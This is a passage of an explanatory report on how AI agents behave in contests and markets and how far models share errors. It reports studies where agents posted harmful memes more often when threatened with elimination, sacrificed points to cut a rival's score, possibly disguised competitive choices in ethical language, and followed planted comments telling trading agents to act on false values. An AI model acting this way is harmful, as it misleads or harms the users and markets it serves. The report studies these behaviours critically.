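Mordo and colleagues found less variety among the agents' documents than in a similar contest between students, although the difference in outright copying was small. After seven rounds, groups of four students averaged 3.8 distinct documents, and groups of four agents averaged 3.6 or 3.75, depending on the prompt. All the agents in a contest used the same model and differed only in their assigned character, such as an English teacher or a professional editor, so some of the similarity probably came from the model. None of the contests varied the reward for a high rank.

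### Language models in the race game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had tested on people. Players choose between two actions, Safe and Unsafe, and Unsafe is faster. The winner takes a prize but may lose everything in a setback. The researchers also created versions for three to five players.

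A model can make legal moves without understanding a game, so Pham and colleagues first tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules and collected 685 answers.

| Type of question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97% |
| Scoring a finished race | 53% |
| Working out the current position | 37% |
| Updating the position after a move | 22% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

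The model got the rules right but could rarely keep track of the race. But it is small and fairly old, and the researchers did not give the test to the seven models whose play they compared with people's. Newer models may understand the game much better.

Those seven models behaved very differently. In the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83%. The human average was 56%, but individual people varied much more than repeated runs of any one model. GPT-5-nano, for example, followed a cautious pattern in 99% of its races, while people did so in 39% of theirs.

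Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum chance of a setback was 10%, and almost never when it was 90%. That fits the payoffs, which favour Unsafe only when the risk is low. Human players had chosen Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%, so at least one model was more sensitive to the stated risk than they were.

Small changes in presentation also affected the agents' choices. When the researchers showed agents the correct arithmetic for the current round, the share of Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, although the two confidence intervals overlap. They also presented the same game to Qwen as eight different stories. Qwen never chose Unsafe in a story about technology companies, but did so up to a third of the time in others. When the researchers then replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the story affected Qwen's choices only when P meant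 Safe. Qwen had failed the comprehension test for this version too, so its choices probably weren't a considered response to competition.

Instructions had the largest effect. Describing a company's chief executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer's prompt may affect how often an agent chooses Unsafe far more than the agent's place in the race does.

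In the races with three to five players and no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading, 30% in the middle and 33% in last place. This fits the theory that competitors gamble when they fall behind, but the way the researchers counted leaders could produce the same pattern even if no agent responded to its position. They counted every player tied for first as a leader, so in a race where everyone always chooses Safe, every choice counts as a leader's.

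Pham and colleagues point out that players who often choose Unsafe tend to take the lead, which biases the results in the other direction. The same bias affected the human experiment. It may explain why the pattern reversed when the prompt described a risk-loving executive, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63% of the time and players in last place 50%. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on position.

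Adding players had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players. Every race offered the same prize for winning, so the experiment doesn't show how agents would behave without a prize.

### Giving up points to stay ahead

An agent that cares about its rank might accept a worse result if its rival does worse still. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such envy-like choices in eight models. In each conversation, a model chose one of four ways to divide points between itself and another model. It could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing what its rival had supposedly chosen. The researchers ran 896 conversations for each of three sets of payoffs. One set was as follows.

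| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | +2 |

Choosing A earns a model the most points. B earns it one point less but turns a two-point deficit into a two-point lead. C and D lower both models' scores without improving the lead, so someone who cares about both points and position has no reason to choose them.

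Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time, and Mistral Small 3.2 consistently did too. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Mistral as cooperative, but suggest that the other two may have used ethical language to disguise a competitive choice. Since all three chose the same option, that distinction relies on their explanations, which may not reveal their actual reasons. B is also a natural compromise for a model that prefers more equal outcomes, because both sides gain and no other option has a smaller gap between them.

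Some choices are harder to explain as fairness. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes accepted losses to reduce its rival's score. In one conversation, Qwen3-30B switched from A to C after its rival moved aggressively, giving up four points to lower the rival's score by eight.

The researchers also asked the models how strongly they agreed with statements about envy, such as finding it hard to bear when another model is more intelligent. Average ratings ranged from 4.7 to 6.7 on a seven-point scale. The statements already contained the emotional language, so these ratings are weak evidence about how the models would act.

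The experiment varied what the models were told about their position but never rewarded them for finishing ahead. Every option had a certain outcome, so the choices don't show how willing the models were to take risks. They suggest that some models will give something up to improve their position even without a prize. Finance professionals in Kirchler and colleagues' experiments also responded to rank without a prize, taking more risk after seeing a league table.

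### Poker without a prize for first place

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used poker to test whether models have stable styles of risk-taking. The six players at each table started with 1,000 chips each. Every model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself and another 30 against five other models.

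GPT-5.4 chose to bet before the shared cards appeared in about 45% of hands against its own copies, while the most cautious models did so in 18% to 23% of hands against theirs. These styles largely persisted at the mixed tables, where four models showed no significant change. GPT-5.4 became bolder there and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already the most cautious, became more cautious, so the gap between them widened.

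Boldness helped GPT-5.4 win hands. It won 31% of hands at the mixed tables and Gemini won 8%, although each model had won about 17% against copies of itself. GPT-5.4 didn't necessarily win the most chips, because a player who enters more hands also has more chances to lose, and a win rate doesn't reflect how large the losses were.

The researchers then gave one player only 500 or 100 chips and left the others with 1,000. Contest theory suggests that a player so far behind should gamble, but most models played fewer hands. GPT-5.4 played about as many hands as before but raised the stakes less often when it had 100 chips, and Gemini's play barely changed. Each comparison is based on only ten sessions.

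This isn't strong evidence against the theory, because the models were prompted to make a legal move, with no mention of rank or winning. A player with few chips also can't win more from each opponent than it bets, which limits how much it can gain by gambling. A direct test would be to run the same tables twice, once with a reward for finishing with the most chips and once with a reward for each chip. If the models with few chips bet more boldly only in the first version, the ranking likely caused it.

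### A contest in which harmful posts lost

Competition doesn't always favour the least scrupulous agent. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models competed to earn points by posting memes to simulated online communities. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability or spread a false claim about a public figure. The agents saw everyone's scores on a live leaderboard. Posting to the same community as a rival cut an agent's points by 30%, and posting the same meme cut them by 15%, so agents had a reason to choose different communities and memes from their rivals.

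| Final place | Model | Points | Harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 22% |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 22% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23% |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50% |
| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 88% |
| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 92% |

Across all ten agents, the correlation between avoiding harmful posts and earning points is 0.88 when calculated from the final standings. Sakib and colleagues report a weaker positive correlation of 0.55.

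The rules of the simulation largely explain this result. Moderators removed 30% of harmful posts and fined the agents responsible. An average harmful meme in the right community earned 5,100 points if it stayed up and lost 3,400 if it was removed, for an expected gain of 2,550. An average funny meme earned about 4,540 with no such risk. In all 98 events, the best harmful option had a lower expected value than the best funny one. The contest therefore shows that good moderation can make harmful posts less profitable than harmless ones, but it doesn't show that harmless agents generally win. The agents knew the chance of removal but not the exact payoffs, and some kept posting harmful memes.

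Agents that had fallen behind also had little reason to take the gamble, since a success earned only about 12% more than an average funny meme. Agents above and below the middle of the leaderboard chose harmful posts at almost the same rate, 37.2% and 37.8%. Both rates are well below the 46% average in the final standings, so they may cover only some of the choices.

Sakib and colleagues argue that punishment failed to deter the agents, because they chose harmful content 63% of the time after a removal and 35% otherwise. Agents that chose harmful memes more often also tended to have more posts removed, but this explains only a small part of the gap. If each agent had chosen harmful memes at its own overall rate throughout, about 50% of choices after a removal would have been harmful, compared with 45% otherwise. A better test of deterrence would compare choices after harmful posts that moderators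 removed with choices after harmful posts that stayed up, since it was mostly luck which harmful posts were removed.

The ten models had also played alone, without a leaderboard. In the low-pressure version of that test, they chose harmful memes 43% of the time on average. In the tournament, six models chose them more often and four less often. The average rose by only about three percentage points, and several rules differed between the two tests, so the leaderboard's effect remains unclear.

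A threat of elimination had a clearer effect in a separate experiment with three models, in which the researchers changed one part of the instructions at a time. Telling an agent that it would be out of the simulation if it missed its target raised the share of harmful choices from 30% to 39% (95% interval for the increase: 1 to 17 percentage points). Neither asking for as many points as possible nor setting a higher target without elimination increased harmful choices. This is good evidence that a cut-off can encourage harmful choices, but the cut-off was a fixed number of points, so an agent's survival did not depend on beating its rivals.

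### Seventeen days of trading

An AI agent can win a short contest by luck alone. In the first season of Alpha Arena, which the research firm Nof1 ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder shared.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
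|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Reported losses vary by source. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* gives GPT-5's loss as more than 62%.

About nine days into the contest, Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (2025) compared the leader's profit at that point with a simulation of random trades in the same currencies, with similar borrowing and trading frequency. Roughly 10% of the random traders did at least as well. If six such traders competed and their results were independent, the chance of at least one matching the leader would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. So even if none of the models had any skill, there was a nearly even chance that one would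 make this much. When the market turned, all six lost money, and none of the final results stood out from random trading.

Borrowing made the results swing widely. A trading record in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* shows that on 20 October, Claude had an account worth about $12,300 and positions worth about $91,000. A 1% fall in the currencies it held would have cut its account by more than 7%. Claude was up 23% at the time but finished down 42%.

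The leaderboard can't be blamed for these large bets, because Nof1 told the models to maximise profit, not to beat one another, and the published prompts show a model its own account but not its rivals'. The prompts also included a measure of return relative to risk, meant to discourage recklessness. The organisers warned that early success might be luck and that one short season couldn't identify the best trader. Anyone who chose a trading model from the final table would still have been selecting partly for large bets that happened to pay off.

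## How far AI models fail together

When cryptocurrency prices fell during the Alpha Arena trading contest, all six AI models lost money. They may have shared a weakness or just held the same currencies. One episode isn't enough to tell which, so researchers compare models' mistakes over hundreds or thousands of questions.

### What averaging cannot remove

Suppose N models estimate the same number, and a user averages their estimates in the hope that the errors will cancel. Each error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by N, and so divides its variance by N²:

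variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged. If ρ is 0.5, the average of even a million models has about half the variance of a single model.

The average of n independent models would have variance σ²/n. The *effective number* of independent models is the n that gives the same variance as the correlated group:

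N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

It can never exceed 1/ρ, however many models the user adds.

| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The bottom row describes copies of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to choose between a true answer and a common misconception. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, so ten of them carried as much information as about 1.4 independent forecasters. Different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them carried as much as about 2.2. The researchers also had copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers in a simulated market. Markets of 5 to 40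 agents were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one agent alone. The formula predicted this lack of improvement well, although it is exact only for averages of numbers and is a rough guide to votes and market prices.

Correlated errors also weaken the panels of models that companies often use to grade other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. But some of those items had no clear answer, because Kohli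 deliberately included sentences on which 100 human annotators had disagreed, and marked a judge wrong whenever it differed from the majority of annotators.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons of models' errors. It covers 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

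More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. The researchers' regression predicts 60% agreement between two HELM models of average accuracy and 74% between two that are each one standard deviation more accurate.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of this agreement was error.

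In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, they score 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. The researchers compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as ability rose.

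Part of this trend could come from errors in the tests. If 3% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that knows the right answers to those questions will be marked wrong on all of them. Those questions would make up a tenth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70%, and nearly a third for a model that scores 90%. Two excellent models would then seem to share mistakes on questions they had both answered correctly.

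Hard questions can also make errors coincide. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and Kohli attributed just 7% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) uses a statistical model that gives every answer option its own difficulty, which accounts for much of the apparent correlation. The amount of "excess" agreement therefore depends heavily on how often the researcher expects independent models to agree. Whatever the cause, a backup that fails on the same question doesn't help the customer, but developers can do more about a shared flaw than about a question that is hard for everyone.

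The trend has exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found that the two best performers' errors were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while the weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90. This is only one pair of strong models, but it shows that high ability doesn't always bring shared mistakes.

Using models from different families may help less than the correlations suggest. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and these errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

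p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%, because even independent models would both accept 4%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a similar pattern in 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, shared errors were slightly more common across families than within them. A more accurate second model can therefore be a better check than one that is less similar to the first.

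### Capable traders and shared information

Traders who make the same mistake can move a price, whereas mistakes on a test don't affect one another. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied whether more capable models trade more alike. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario and estimated how strongly the model responded to the price gap. They then subtracted that response and calculated the correlation between the two models' remaining behaviour in each of the 21 pairs.

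Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, whether the researchers measured capability by Arena rating or by a test of knowledge and reasoning. Capability and a shared provider together explained just under half of the variation between pairs when the researchers used the Arena rating, and 58% when they used the test. Capability accounted for almost all of this, because having the same provider made no statistically significant difference.

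The remaining behaviour of a single model had a variance of 0.021. Ross and colleagues estimated that averaging over any number of such models would leave a variance of 0.010. By the formula above, this implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so a market full of these models would be equivalent to about two independent traders.

The evidence for the link with capability is weaker than it appears from the statistics. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The appendix lists eight models, two from each of four providers. If the seven came from that list, only three pairs shared a provider, too few to rule out an effect of sharing one. The behaviour left after removing the response to the price gap can also include sensible choices, so two models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's view would count as correlated. A less capable model may also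 answer more erratically, which would lower its correlation with others even if it shared their biases.

Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market for one asset. Its true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. As the model's copies replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely. With no noise traders left, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the agents all had accurate information, acting alike corrected the price faster.

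In another version, every agent read eight comments each round that claimed the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When the true value jumped to 120 and the price was still near 100, an agent that believed the comments would think the asset was worth about 90, and sell. With only AI traders in the market, the average price error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time. When the comments mixed ordinary good and bad news, all three models made every trade in the right direction.

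The same tendency to act alike can steady or distort a market, depending on the quality of the shared information. But the comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how well the agents followed instructions. Each market contained copies of only one model, so the experiment can't show whether a mix of models would have done better. The simulations also don't test whether more capable models make a market riskier, since the copies would have acted alike at any level of ability.

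Agents that react the same way can do damage even when the news is true. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, warn that builders of trading agents copy a few published designs and use the same models and news feeds. In their simulated market, with no false news planted, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

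Traders can act alike because they share information or because they copy one another. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, looked for copying. They repeated a 2009 experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals with four language models. An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time, saw the earlier trades and decided whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Herding meant trading with the majority regardless of the private signal.

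In one version, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so traders always did best to follow their own signals. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another, the price adjusted slowly, so copying earlier traders was sometimes more profitable. In that version, the models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The models never herded in either version, and Hansen and Lee (2026) put the professionals' herding at only about 5% of decisions in the first and 6% in the second. Much of the rest of the gap between the models and the professionals came from professionals who traded against the crowd or didn't trade at all.

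The models acted independently partly because they failed to learn from other traders. In one round, most earlier traders had bought and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that it should sell because, after a bad signal, the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100 and so an expected value of 30. The earlier purchases raised the expected value to 83, so the model should have bought.

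Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding would be the most profitable choice. The models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the game's currency. Telling them to act as professional traders who maximise profit had not been enough. A bank that trained an agent to exploit such opportunities might therefore create herding that an ordinary language model doesn't show.

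The experiment gave agents private signals, which limits what we can learn from it about markets. In real markets, thousands of agents may read the same report and reach the same conclusion without copying anyone, as in Ross and colleagues' simulation. The experiment also left out reputational herding, because its agents had no careers to protect.

### Why models make the same mistakes

A shared supplier explains some of the similarity. On Hugging Face, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two models with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. Both effects are small compared with the 29 points by which the average pair's agreement exceeded random choice, so switching suppliers would remove only part of the overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated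 Failure Across Language Models* (2026) suggests that how models produce their answers also matters. Its measure of correlated failure was 48% lower where models seemed to generate answers most differently than where they seemed most similar, and a decline remained after adjusting for capability.

The best causal evidence on why models fail together concerns training methods. In preference tuning, developers train a model to favour answers that people or another model rated more highly. Begin and colleagues compared the open model Tulu 3 before and after this step. The correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. For ten copies of the large version, the effective number of independent copies falls from 1.9 to 1.3, although each copy became more accurate.

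But these are copies of a single model. Preference tuning makes one model's answers more consistent, so its copies are bound to share more mistakes. Tuning could do that without making OpenAI's models more like Google's. A direct test would compare models from different developers before and after tuning. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and shared mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. This is consistent with tuning also increasing shared mistakes across developers, but doesn't prove it.

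Overlapping training data is another plausible cause, since developers collect much of the same text from the internet. None of these studies changed the data while keeping everything else fixed, so how much it contributes is unknown.

Leaderboards could add to the overlap, because developers competing for votes on Arena have reason to tune their models to the same users. But OpenAI was using human preferences to train language models by 2022, before Arena existed, and a developer with no interest in rankings would still want users to like its answers.

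None of the studies compares developers who compete for rank with similar developers who don't. More capable models may share mistakes because their developers chase the same benchmarks, or because good models learn the same things from the same text. Game-theoretic models of leaderboards predict convergence under some rules and specialisation under others, so they don't settle whether ranking is the cause either. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers could train several different base models twice, once rewarding them for beating one another and once for the absolute quality of their answers, and then compare their errors on new tasks.

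### From everyday errors to joint disasters

Even if we knew the exact correlation between every pair of models, we couldn't work out how often all of them fail at once.

| | Joint failures fall on the same days | Joint failures fall on different days |
|---|---|---|
| Each model fails | 100 days | 100 days |
| Each pair fails together | 10 days | 10 days |
| All three fail together | 10 days | 0 days |

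Each model fails on 10% of days and each pair fails together on 1%, as expected if the models were independent, so every correlation in the table is zero. But three independent models would be expected to all fail together on one day, whereas here they do so on either ten days or none.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this for any group of three or more and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were so few joint failures, but its 95% confidence interval, 3.0% to 8.1%, lies above the prediction.

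The format of a test can also hide joint failures. Chen asked models the same 79 science questions with and without a list of possible answers. With the list, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without it, all the models got the same 10 questions wrong. Guessing probably explains much of the difference, since 52 models that each guessed among four options would all be wrong only about once in three million questions. Most large comparisons of shared mistakes use multiple-choice tests, so they may understate how often every model fails.

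Rare disasters are even harder to detect from a correlation. Suppose ten models each fail independently on 10% of ordinary tasks, and one task in 1,000 triggers a shared flaw that makes all ten fail badly. The correlation between any two models' failures is only 0.009, and the effective number of independent models is 9.3 out of 10. But all ten fail together once in 1,000 tasks, instead of once in 10 billion. A correlation estimated from 1,000 tasks would have a standard error of about 0.03, which is too large to detect the flaw. An evaluator who searched the same 1,000 tasks for ones that all ten models failed would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

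Conversely, two models might get the same historical dates wrong because they learned from the same web pages, while their rare dangerous failures come from unrelated faults in the software around them. A high correlation in ordinary errors is a reason to look for shared disasters, but it doesn't measure how many there are.

Hansen and Lee's trading experiment contains a small example of a flaw that ordinary tests miss. When white signaled good news and blue signaled bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never traded the wrong way, buying on bad news and selling on good. When the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one, against the usual associations, every copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision the wrong way round. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same company, traded much as it had with the original colors.

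## Changing what earns the reward

Evaluators can change which results earn a reward, but a rule that removes one bad incentive often creates another. The table compares how several rules treat a competitor that makes its results more variable, hides the risk of a rare disaster, or takes the same risks as its rivals.

| What earns the reward | More variable results | A rare hidden disaster | Sharing rivals' risks |
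|---|---|---|---|
| First place | Rewarded | Rewarded | Punished, except for the leader |
| Any place but last | Punished | Rewarded if the test is short | Rewarded |
| First place, with an equal penalty for last | No effect if the spread is symmetrical | Usually rewarded | No effect among equals |
| Being closest to a fixed target | Punished | Punished if careful work hits the target | Punished |
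| Being closest to the group's average | Punished | Depends on what rivals do | Rewarded |
| Reaching a pass mark | Rewarded just below the mark | Punished if careful work passes | No effect unless the mark moves |
| Adding what the group lacks | Little effect | Little effect until the disaster happens | Punished |

### The most moderate result

Hvide found that prizes for first place encourage gambling and low effort, and proposed giving the highest prize to the contestant with the "most moderate" output instead. Contestants can then settle on low risk and high effort.

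One way to define moderation is closeness to a target that the organiser announces in advance. Suppose ten contestants each have scores that average the target, with a standard deviation of 1. If one of them triples its standard deviation, its chance of being closest falls from 10% to about 3%. If the highest score won instead, the same change would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 31%.

The target has to be about right. If it is five units above what anyone averages, the closest result is nearly always the highest one, and the gambler again wins about 31% of the time. If the target is too low, a developer loses the prize by building a better model. To set it correctly, the organiser would need to know in advance how well developers could do, which is hard when models improve every few months.

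A good target also keeps the risky agent from the earlier example, which loses 5,000 points on one task in 1,000, from winning. On a test of 300 tasks, its careful rivals score 270, while it scores 300 unless it takes that loss. It never wins if the target is 270, but if the target is 300 it wins as often as it would in an ordinary ranking.

An organiser could avoid choosing a target by rewarding the result closest to the group's average, but that would encourage imitation. If results have standard deviation σ and any two have correlation ρ, the gap between one of n contestants and the average of the others has variance

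(1 − ρ)σ² · n/(n − 1).

With ten contestants, the gap between one contestant's result and the average of the other nine has a standard deviation of 1.05σ if results are independent and 0.47σ if their correlation is 0.8, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. A contestant can therefore more than halve its typical distance from the average by taking the same risks as its rivals. If they all fail together, the average falls too, so no contestant is far below it.

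### Flatter prizes and a penalty for last place

Flatter prizes reduce gambling without a target, and they help most when gambling lowers the average result. Suppose ten of Nutz and Zhang's players each watch a number that starts at 100 and loses 1 point on average over any period in which its random movement has a standard deviation of 10. By their formulas, replacing a single prize with equal prizes for all but the last-placed player raises the average final result from 47 to 98 and lowers the expected best result from 166 to 105.

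A leaderboard's organiser can publish a top tier instead of an exact order, though it doesn't decide how much business first place brings. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) found that relaxed selection need not lower the winners' quality when there are enough applicants for each place. There is also some field evidence that flatter rewards reduce risk-taking. According to Fang and colleagues, a 2019 study by Kim found that mutual funds took less risk over a period when investors' money became less concentrated on the top-ranked funds.

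But flat prizes can give contestants a reason to take the same risks as their rivals. When all but the last contestant win, taking different risks makes a contestant more likely to finish last.

Gilpatric (2009), in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, kept the first prize, W, and added a penalty, L, for coming last. In a ten-player contest, a contestant with an enormous spread of outcomes comes first almost half the time and last almost half the time, so it can expect almost (W − L)/2. A contestant with the same spread as the others can expect (W − L)/10. With a prize of 10 and no penalty, choosing the enormous spread raises the expected reward from 1 to almost 5. With a penalty of 10, the expected reward is 0 with either spread.

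The penalty does not weaken effort. Better average performance makes a contestant more likely to come first and less likely to come last, so the incentive to work depends on the prize plus the penalty, W + L. The incentive to gamble depends on the difference, W − L. A prize of 5 and a penalty of 5 produce as much effort as a prize of 10 alone, without rewarding a wider spread. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2008) showed in *Carrots and Sticks* that whether punishing the bottom can draw out more effort than rewarding the top depends on how ability is distributed among the contestants.

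In *Grind or Gamble?* (2016), Andersson, Holm and Wengström tested these ideas with groups of three. Participants could pay to raise their average score, the spread of their scores or both, each on a scale from 0 to 30. The prizes always added up to 360 Danish crowns, about $61.

| Prizes for first, second and third (crowns) | Predicted effort | Predicted spread |
|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 10 |
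| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 0 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 0 |

Participants paid for substantial spread when the winner took everything, as theory predicted, but the schemes differed less than expected. The winner-takes-all prize was the least popular and didn't produce significantly more effort than the others. The scheme that left only the loser with nothing did best overall, with fairly high effort and little spread. The people who worked hardest also tended to buy the most spread, so an organiser who excluded gamblers might lose the most productive contestants.

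Participants in that experiment could only widen the spread of their results equally in both directions. The risk of a hidden disaster is lopsided, and a penalty for last place is a poor deterrent against it. On the 300-task test, the risky agent comes first 74% of the time and last 26% of the time. If its nine rivals are careful, the penalty has to be about four times the prize before the risky policy stops being advantageous. On a 100-task test, no penalty is large enough. The risky agent comes last only 9.5% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten agents were equally careful, so a larger penalty makes the risky policy more attractive.

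People do find such gambles when the prizes reward them. Fang and colleagues let participants build their own distributions of results with a fixed average. When the main difference in prizes was between the worst performers and the rest, participants chose distributions with a small chance of a very poor result.

Penalizing last place is more practical in a closed contest, such as a company's trial of five suppliers, than on a public leaderboard. Last place on a public leaderboard usually belongs to an old or small model whose developer has nothing to lose, and a developer could enter a deliberately poor model so that it takes the penalty instead of a better one.

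### Pass marks

A pass mark gives the same reward to everyone who reaches it, whatever their rivals do. If the mark on the 300-task test is 270, the careful agents always pass, while the risky agent passes 74% of the time. The risky agent gains nothing from its extra 30 points and loses the reward when it has a disaster. Under a ranking, by contrast, the careful agents lose whenever the risky one avoids disaster. But if the mark is set too high, such as at 280, only the risky agent can pass.

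A developer just below the pass mark has reason to take more risk. If its average is one unit short and its standard deviation is 1, it passes 16% of the time, and tripling the standard deviation raises this to 37%. For a developer one unit above the mark, the same change would lower the chance of passing from 84% to 63%, so it has reason to avoid the added risk. Sakib and colleagues' agents chose more harmful memes when missing a fixed target meant elimination, which fits this pattern. Making the reward rise gradually with performance around the mark would weaken the incentive to take risks. Fang and colleagues also cite a 2022 model by Jin and Noe, in which combining rewards for rank with strong rewards for absolute performance led to less risk-taking than either would alone.

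Replacing comparison with a pass mark removes the protection against common shocks that first attracted economists to comparison. Suppose a developer's score averages two units above the mark, and its own luck has a standard deviation of 1. It passes 98% of the time. If errors in the test or changes in its difficulty add a common shock with a standard deviation of 2, it passes 81% of the time. Developers also tend to fail at the same time. When the shock lowers every score by three units, only 16% of such developers pass.

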